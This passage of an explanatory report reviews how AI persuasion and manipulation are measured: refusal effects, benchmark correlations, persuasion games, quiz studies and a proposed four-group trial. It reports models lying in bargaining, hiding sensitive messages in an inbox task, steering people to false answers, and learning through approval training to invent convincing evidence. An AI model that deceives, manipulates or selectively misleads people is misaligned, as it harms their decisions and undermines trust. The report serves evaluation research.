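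However, the 90% covers only the 30 requests that the newer model agreed to, and these may have been the easiest. If the older model had succeeded in 28 of the same 30, it would have slightly outperformed the newer model, which succeeded in 27, and the apparent doubling of ability would come entirely from which requests the newer model declined. Without information about the other 70, the newer model's success rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

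The same problem affects the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 91% success rate covers about a third of the paragraphs, so its rate on the full set could be anywhere from about 33% to 97%. GPT-4.1-mini both sorted the paragraphs and played the target, so it may have been more likely to label a paragraph as supporting the claim when it found the paragraph convincing. That would make the success rates too high.

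Researchers could reduce the first problem by comparing two models only on the combinations of question and strategy that both attempted. This would leave few paragraphs to compare if a model declines to write 84% of them, so developers would do better to test a version from before the final safety training. A different model could sort the paragraphs, and people could check a sample.

### Does the type of task matter?

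The five tests that don't need manipulation had a mean correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three reliable tests that do need it had a mean correlation of only 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the other five. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was among the top two models on four of the five tests that don't need manipulation and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests that do.

Refusals and capability explain much of this apparent evidence for two separate skills. Agreement within the two groups exceeded agreement across them by 0.40, but this gap fell to 0.16 without direct refusals and to 0.13 after the researchers removed the effect of capability. MakeMeSay also doesn't fit the split well, since its ranking followed capability as closely as Rewrite Text's did.

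Eight tests are also very few for finding such patterns. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping them, such as by topic, length of conversation and scoring method. With that many attempts, some grouping is likely to look significant by chance. None of the groupings was significant after correction for the number tried. Dividing the tests by whether they need manipulation gave p = 0.036 before correction and 0.39 after.

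Scoring method showed no clear pattern in this study, but it can matter even when the task is the same. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compares 22 human and AI debaters on how persuasive people found their arguments, based on 9,702 pairwise choices, and on who won under formal rules that track each side's commitments. The nine AI debaters took all the top places for perceived persuasiveness but ranked substantially lower under the formal rules.

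### Manipulation in bargaining, sales and debate

All nine tests include an instruction to persuade, so they measure ability and willingness. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, studied how often models choose to manipulate under different conditions. They ran 13,590 trials with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

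Three conditions varied in every setting: whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain or lose, and how hard it was to succeed honestly. The table shows which condition had the most influence in each setting.

| Setting | What counts as manipulation | Strongest influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a valuation by more than 10% | Penalty for lying |
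| Village Commons | Keeping tokens back from a common fund | Instructions |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false claim | Jurors' initial views |
| Sales | False or misleading answers to a buyer | Quality of the product |
| Committee | Favouring an affiliated candidate in private ratings | Quality of the candidates |
| Inbox Triage | Hiding messages on a sensitive topic | Instructions |

In Bargaining, two players divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. If both have a true value of 50 and report it honestly, each gets 50 tokens, but a player who claims 150 while the other stays honest gets 75. When lying carried a penalty of 250, which is always more than a lie can gain, Llama lied about as often as before, while the other five models almost stopped. Which model appears most honest therefore depends on the penalty as well as the setting.

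Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how often they manipulated when the instructions permitted it. The mean rank correlation between pairs of the first five settings was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs were negatively correlated. The lowest correlations were −0.60 for Debate and Village Commons and −0.54 for Debate and Sales.

Results from a single setting could easily mislead a buyer. In Bargaining, Llama lied slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.7 (9.5% against 11.9%, averaged over all conditions). But in Inbox Triage, Claude almost never hid messages. When the instructions permitted hiding them, Llama mishandled messages on the sensitive topic 72 percentage points more often than other messages.

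Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate that carries over from one task to another. The mean correlation of 0.055 is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it comes from only six models. The standard error for a single pair of tasks is about 0.45, so even a correlation of −0.60 could be chance. For the mean of ten pairs, the standard error is roughly 0.14, so the result is compatible with the 0.25 found by Dementaviciute and colleagues.

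The six measures also count different things. A model that keeps its tokens in Village Commons may be selfish without misleading anyone. The Debate score measures efficacy, or how far the jurors moved, while the Sales score counts false and misleading answers even if the buyer ignores them. Two measures like these could rank the models differently even if each model had a stable tendency to manipulate.

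The finding that different conditions matter in different settings is better supported. Zaman and colleagues predicted that the instructions would have more influence than difficulty in Inbox Triage, and they had about six times as much. Yue and colleagues likewise found in CogManip that tactics changed with the situation. Models flattered users and encouraged dependence most when offering emotional support, and they were more likely to invent facts or cite false authorities when advising on purchases, public issues or life plans. A test set in a shop could therefore miss the tactics that matter most in a companion chatbot.

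### The same problems in other safety tests

Researchers had already found that safety scores can depend on general capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues combined twelve capability tests into one score and compared it with scores on safety tests, where higher scores meant safer models. Their main analysis covered 26 chat models that are now old, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B.

Capability correlated strongly with scores on tests of what a model knows, at 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on tests of how a model behaves tended to fall as capability rose. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.67) and did worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of story games that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour (−0.50).

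Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. The reverse mistake is also possible in persuasion tests, where a model's refusals can be presented as a lack of ability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 tests of capability and safety and analysing 48 of the tests. Tests of the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently. Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, ranked them so similarly that they may not measure separate abilities. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so these problems aren't limited to one generation.

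Some tests may not measure what their names suggest. In BBQ, a bias test, a model might read that a man and a woman go to the gym together and then be asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that it can't tell from the passage. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

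Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring format predicted agreement between tests better than the concept being measured did, especially when a judge model did the scoring. Dementaviciute and colleagues found no such pattern, but with only eight tests they could easily have missed one. A developer that switches from a fixed rule to a judge model between releases may therefore change the models' ranking even if the task stays the same.

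Weak agreement between the tests doesn't prove that any of them is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several parts that don't rise and fall together. MakeMePay and MakeMeSay could both be good tests, since swindling someone and steering small talk towards a secret word may depend on different skills. But it would be a mistake to treat either score as a measure of manipulation in general.

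A single score also misses some differences in models' willingness to comply. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed how 81 models responded to HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. Giving each model separate refusal scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text predicted its responses better than giving it one overall score. The direct and embedded scores had a correlation of 0.79, but the copyright score had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with them.

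Copyright is a special case, because a model can reproduce only text that it has memorised. But using separate numbers for direct and embedded requests still improved the predictions slightly when Stewart and colleagues left copyright out. Three other refusal tests couldn't separate the models, because almost every model passed almost every item. Researchers therefore have to count refusals, including indirect ones, in the persuasion test itself, rather than correct its scores with a general refusal rate from another test.

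## Separating better reasoning from better manipulation

A new model that scores higher than its predecessor on a manipulation test may have become better at manipulating people, or it may have better reasoning and more knowledge. Several experiments help distinguish these explanations. In a persuasion game, OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than people when it was told what the target believed and wanted, but worse than people when it had to find out. In a quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards both true and false answers. A direct answer would require comparing an older and a newer model with and without manipulative tactics, which none of these experiments does.

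### Two positions

On one view, manipulation is general reasoning applied to people. This general-skill view rests on three premises:

- Influencing a person takes abilities that other tasks also need, such as knowing facts, following instructions and predicting what will happen next.
- A model's ability to manipulate therefore rises with its general capability.
- Where manipulation scores depart from capability, the cause is willingness, because some capable models decline the task.

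If all this is true, a developer could predict a model's manipulation score from its score on a knowledge test and its refusal rate, and a separate manipulation test would add no information.

The separate-skill view is that manipulation is a distinct ability that needs its own test. It also has three premises:

- Training can make a model more or less manipulative while its reasoning stays the same.
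- A model's reasoning can improve without making it better at manipulation.
- These changes affect how well the model manipulates, not only how willing it is or how much it writes.

On the general-skill view, the bank adviser who invents a deadline succeeds because he knows the product and correctly predicts how the customer will react. On the separate-skill view, a colleague who understands pensions better and is just as willing to lie might still be bad at manipulating customers, because he can't tell when one is about to give way.

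### Does capability predict manipulation?

Persuasion depends on some general abilities, since small models often failed to write a usable political message. This supports the premise about shared abilities mainly for weak models, because leading models rarely fail in this way.

The evidence that manipulation rises with capability is mixed. Among the nine persuasion tests run on the same fifteen models, the ranking on Subjective Opinion correlated at 0.90 with general capability, while the ranking on MakeMeSay correlated at 0.58. Squaring these figures shows that capability accounts for 81% of the variation in ranks on Subjective Opinion but only 34% on MakeMeSay. A developer who already knew a model's capability score would therefore still learn a good deal from running MakeMeSay.

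Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that similar results across the tests wouldn't prove that they measure persuasion, but reliably different results show that they can't all measure the same thing. This is a problem for the general-skill view, because tests of general capability would give similar results. It is also a problem for the view that manipulation is one separate skill, because results on the tests that need manipulation barely agreed with one another.

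Refusals explain part of the disagreement among the persuasion tests, as the general-skill view predicts. But even excluding refusals, these tests agree with each other much less than tests of general capability do.

In OpenAI's results, deep research was much better than GPT-4.5 at repairing software but far worse at MakeMeSay. Refusals don't explain this, because neither model refused the task. A defender of the general-skill view could reply that software repair is itself a narrow skill. But the more narrowly we have to choose a capability test to predict manipulation, the closer it comes to being a manipulation test.

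### Can manipulation change while reasoning stays the same?

In the UK trials, choosing the most persuasive of several drafts made Llama models' replies more persuasive without changing the models themselves. However, the chosen replies may have contained better reasons or more facts, so this doesn't show that manipulation improved.

Manipulative behaviour can also change without a change in reasoning. When instructed to manipulate on public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics far more often but was not significantly more successful. This result is therefore much better evidence about the model's behaviour than about its ability.

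Neither view accounts for speed. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. A new model could therefore score higher by writing longer replies, without reasoning or manipulating any better. Success can also come mainly from planning, as it did for Cicero in Diplomacy.

The separate-skill view needs evidence that the ability to manipulate can change independently of reasoning, and these cases don't provide it. The experiments below come closer to providing it because their designers controlled what the persuader knew, whether it argued for a true or false claim, or what the model learned in training.

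### Finding out what the target believes

Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others believe and want. Psychologists often test it by asking children where Sally will look for a marble that she left in a basket and someone else moved to a box while she was away. A child can answer correctly by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about Sally's beliefs. Persuaders often need more than this rule, because they have to learn what someone believes and then choose words that will change that belief. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with a game.

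The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. Two facts are enough to win the target over, two others ruin the attempt, and the remaining five make no difference. If the target learns everything, it chooses a proposal that the persuader doesn't want, so the persuader has to select which facts to reveal, and it can't lie about them.

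The target is a program that always picks the best proposal given its values and what it knows. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and flattery and pressure have no effect on it. In some games the persuader can see the target's values and knowledge, while in the others it has to ask about them.

A persuader could also win by luck. If it discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

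P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in square brackets is the chance of disclosing both winning facts, given that the persuader has avoided the harmful ones. P is highest at six disclosures, where it is 7.5%.

The study compared 124 people with o1-preview over about 200 games of each kind. When the persuaders could see the target's beliefs and values, o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When they had to ask about them, people won 29% and o1-preview did significantly worse. The paper's figures for o1-preview range from 10% to 20%, which is not clearly better than chance.

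DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of games when it could see the target's beliefs, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won at most 20%. When the beliefs were hidden, all four did about as badly as o1-preview. Better reasoning therefore made models much better at choosing what to disclose, which is one part of persuasion, but had little effect when they also had to find out about the target. This supports the premise that reasoning can improve without making a model better at influencing others.

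The models failed mainly because they didn't ask questions. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. Hinting that the model might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help much. But when the researchers made it choose on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80% of games with hidden beliefs. That figure comes from only 20 games, so the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

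It seems that o1-preview could use the answers well but rarely asked the questions. Defenders of the general-skill view can fairly say that asking before acting is a general habit, useful to a doctor or a programmer as well as a persuader. If so, a developer who trained the next model to ask users more questions could turn a failing score on this game into a very high one. The higher score would reflect a real increase in the model's ability to influence people, even though the developer hadn't taught it anything specific to manipulation.

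### The same game with human targets

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, OpenAI's more advanced reasoning model from April 2025. They then replaced the program with people. In one experiment, participants played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal for that role. In another, participants chose according to their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows the share of games that persuaders won.

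| Persuader | Target | Beliefs shown | Beliefs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Program | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | Program | 78% | 10–20% |
| o3 | Program | 65% | 6% |
| People | People playing a role | 35% | 34% |
| o3 | People playing a role | 66% | 51% |
| People | People with their own values | 54% | 37% |
| o3 | People with their own values | 94% | 43% |

Against the program, o3 was no better than o1-preview. It disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game when the target's beliefs were hidden. Disclosing five or six facts at random would win about 7% of games, close to o3's 6%. o3's lower score when the beliefs were visible may reflect differences in how the researchers prompted the two models, so it isn't good evidence of a decline. The result may not hold for the leading models of 2026, since o3 dates from 2025.

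o3 did well against people even when it didn't know their beliefs, and it hardly asked about them. To find out why, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the role-playing experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of people whose beliefs it couldn't see, but the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%.

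Something other than well-chosen facts must have moved these people, possibly rhetoric. In one conversation, o3 tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. But there are also innocent explanations. Across all the role-playing games, people almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. In another 20%, they made a different choice that was equally good as far as they knew. When two proposals looked equally good, people may have chosen the persuader's favourite to be helpful, whereas the program always kept its original choice.

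The experiments with people are also much less precise. The researchers dropped 182 of 413 games in the role-playing experiment and 224 of 422 in the other because the target's initial choice didn't fit the assigned or estimated values. The 94% figure comes from 18 games.

Still, o3 could persuade people without the careful questioning that the program required, so a high persuasion score doesn't show that a model understands its targets well. But a developer who had tested o3 only on the program with hidden beliefs would have wrongly concluded that it could hardly persuade anyone.

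### Steering people towards true and false answers

If a model persuades people through good reasoning, it should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each of 888 people answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, common misconceptions and future events. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human. The persuader argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for.

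The table shows the percentage of questions that quiz takers answered correctly.

| Persuader | Argued for the correct answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean Claude was better at deceiving, because accuracy had far more room to fall than to rise. People working alone got 70.2% of answers right and 29.8% wrong. Claude corrected a net 41% of the wrong answers and turned a net 22% of the right ones into errors. For human persuaders, the corresponding figures were 26% and 11%.

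By this measure, both kinds of persuader did about twice as well when arguing for the correct answer. Quiz takers may have been weighing the arguments, or the gap may have arisen because many of the wrong answers were probably guesses, which are easier to change than answers someone knows to be right.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders is more informative. It was 4.4 points for correct answers and 7.3 for wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Measured by how often quiz takers followed the persuader, it was 3.5 points for correct answers and 10.3 for wrong ones, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Claude outperformed people on both measures even when arguing for wrong answers, so better arguments for true answers can't be the whole reason for its lead. It may still have used the same knowledge and fluency to make false answers sound plausible.

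A follow-up found a clearer contrast with DeepSeek v3, which was no better than people at arguing for correct answers but significantly better at arguing for wrong ones. Contrary to the general-skill view, misleading people seems to be a separate skill here, but the evidence is weak. Quiz takers already followed human persuaders about 90% of the time when they argued for correct answers, so DeepSeek had little room to do better. The human results also came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned participants to DeepSeek or human persuaders.

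In its messages, Claude used more words that express total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and these accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point overall lead. Liu, Salvi and colleagues treat this as tentative because they didn't control the wording, and confident language may accompany other features of Claude's style. If confidence does persuade people regardless of the truth, a new model could become more persuasive by sounding surer without reasoning any better.

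Quiz takers also became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the tenth. The share did not fall significantly when Claude argued for correct answers, or when human persuaders argued for either. Researchers comparing generations therefore need to give every model the same number of questions, because a shorter quiz would make a deceptive model look more effective.

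### Training a model to win approval

Developers often train models by rewarding answers that a reward model predicts people will rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes models more correct or only more convincing.

A small Llama 2 model was trained to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them. In a similar experiment, ten students had ten minutes to check each program written by a small coding model.

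The training raised people's approval rate for the models' work by 6 to 14 points but hardly improved the work's correctness. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers or faulty programs.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments about stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
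| Programs, the two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not training in general.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this result. During training, the program cut off the stories so early that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the stories, so it couldn't be used to check whether an answer was right. These problems cast doubt on the result's apparent support for the separate-skill view, which needs a model that becomes more misleading while staying equally good at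 the task.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer Llama model, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two experiments, but they found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues said the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators also can't check everything. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention it, though they accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people.

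The cut stories make it hard to separate reasoning from manipulation. A model that sees about a tenth of a story can't answer most of the questions, however well it reasons. Its accuracy would have stayed near 50% even if its reasoning had improved, so the flat accuracy doesn't show that reasoning stayed the same. The experiment shows only that a model can learn to make wrong answers more convincing when training rewards approval and gives it no way to work out the right ones.

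### An invented trial with four groups

A more direct test would compare an older and a newer model under two sets of instructions, one allowing only accurate facts and sound reasons and the other allowing any tactic, including guilt and false urgency. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of the four combinations of model and instructions, or to a control group that has a neutral conversation. The table gives invented results, measured as the shift in opinion on a 100-point scale relative to the control group.

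| | Honest argument only | Any tactic | Added by other tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Newer model | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Gain | 4 | 7 | 3 |

With any tactic allowed, the newer model moves opinions twice as far as the older one. A developer who ran only that half of the trial might report that the ability to manipulate had doubled. The honest groups show that 4 points of the 7-point gain come from better honest argument. The other 3 come from the growth in what other tactics add, from 1 point to 4:

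14 − 7 = (10 − 6) + [(14 − 10) − (7 − 6)]

In the simplest form of the general-skill view, better reasoning would raise both columns, so we wouldn't need to measure them separately. The gain would come entirely from honest argument if the result were 10 and 11, and entirely from other tactics if it were 6 and 10.

Measuring the 3-point figure precisely requires a large trial because the figure combines the chance errors of four groups. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after the analysis accounts for people's initial views. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 3-point figure would be about 2.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points, researchers would need about 1,400 people per group, or 5,600 across the four groups that talk to the models.

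The two models would also have to write messages of the same length at the same speed. Otherwise, the newer model might gain 4 points in the honest group just by writing more.

### Where the calculation fails

True facts can mislead people if a model selects them for that purpose. In the persuasion game with o1-preview and o3, for example, the persuader can't lie, but it wins by leading the target to a proposal that the target would reject if it knew everything. If the newer model is better at this kind of selection, the trial counts the improvement as honest argument.

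Researchers could check for this by giving participants a full and balanced summary after the conversation and asking for their opinion again. Suppose the summary removes 1 of the older model's 6 points in the honest group and 3 of the newer model's 10. After the summary, the gain from argument is 7 − 5 = 2 points instead of 4, and the other 5 points of the total gain come from selective facts and other tactics. This correction may be too large, because the opposing arguments in a balanced summary could also weaken the effect of a fair case.

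Better reasoning may also help a model choose its tactics. A newer model might be no better at writing a guilt appeal but better at working out who would respond to one. The extra effect would be counted as manipulation in the trial, while a defender of the general-skill view would attribute it to reasoning, and both descriptions would be correct.

To measure the two parts, researchers could add groups in which a computer picks the tactic at random and the model only carries it out. If the older model's tactics still add 1 point but the newer model's add 2 instead of 4, 1 point of the 3-point gap between the models comes from using tactics more skilfully and 2 come from choosing them better. This would show what has changed between the models, even if people still disagreed about whether choosing tactics well is a manipulation skill.

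The instructions may not work as intended either. A model told to argue honestly might still use manipulative tactics, so people would have to check its replies. A model that declines to manipulate would get similar scores in both groups even if it were able to manipulate. Telling a model to be honest could also make it cautious and dull, as Gemini seemed to be in the health experiments, and the trial would then understate how well it can argue honestly.

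The result can also depend on whether researchers compare points or percentages. In the invented trial, other tactics increase the older model's effect by 17% and the newer model's by 40%, and the increase is also larger in points. But if the newer model had scored 10 without other tactics and 11.7 with them, they would have added more points than before (1.7 against 1) but the same percentage. Researchers should decide which comparison matters before they see the results.

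### What each design can separate

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing capability from test rankings | Scores for knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, by calculation | Skill at reading people, which those scores don't cover, and refusals |
| Sending the most persuasive of several drafts | The model that writes the drafts | Whether the chosen drafts persuade by reasons or by pressure |
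| Showing or hiding the target's beliefs | The model, the rules and a target that ignores pressure | Flattery, pressure and lies, and whether the model fails only because it doesn't ask |
| Comparing a person's choice with a program's after the same conversation | Every message | Whether people responded to rhetoric or were just being helpful |
| Arguing for true or false answers | The persuader and the set of questions | Pressure and false confidence used to support true answers, and limited room for improvement |
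| Testing before and after approval training | The starting model and the questions | Changes in reasoning, if the model lacks the information it needs to answer |
| Comparing two models with honest argument and with any tactic | The topics, message length, speed and mix of participants | Misleading selections of true facts, and whether a model chooses tactics better or uses them better |
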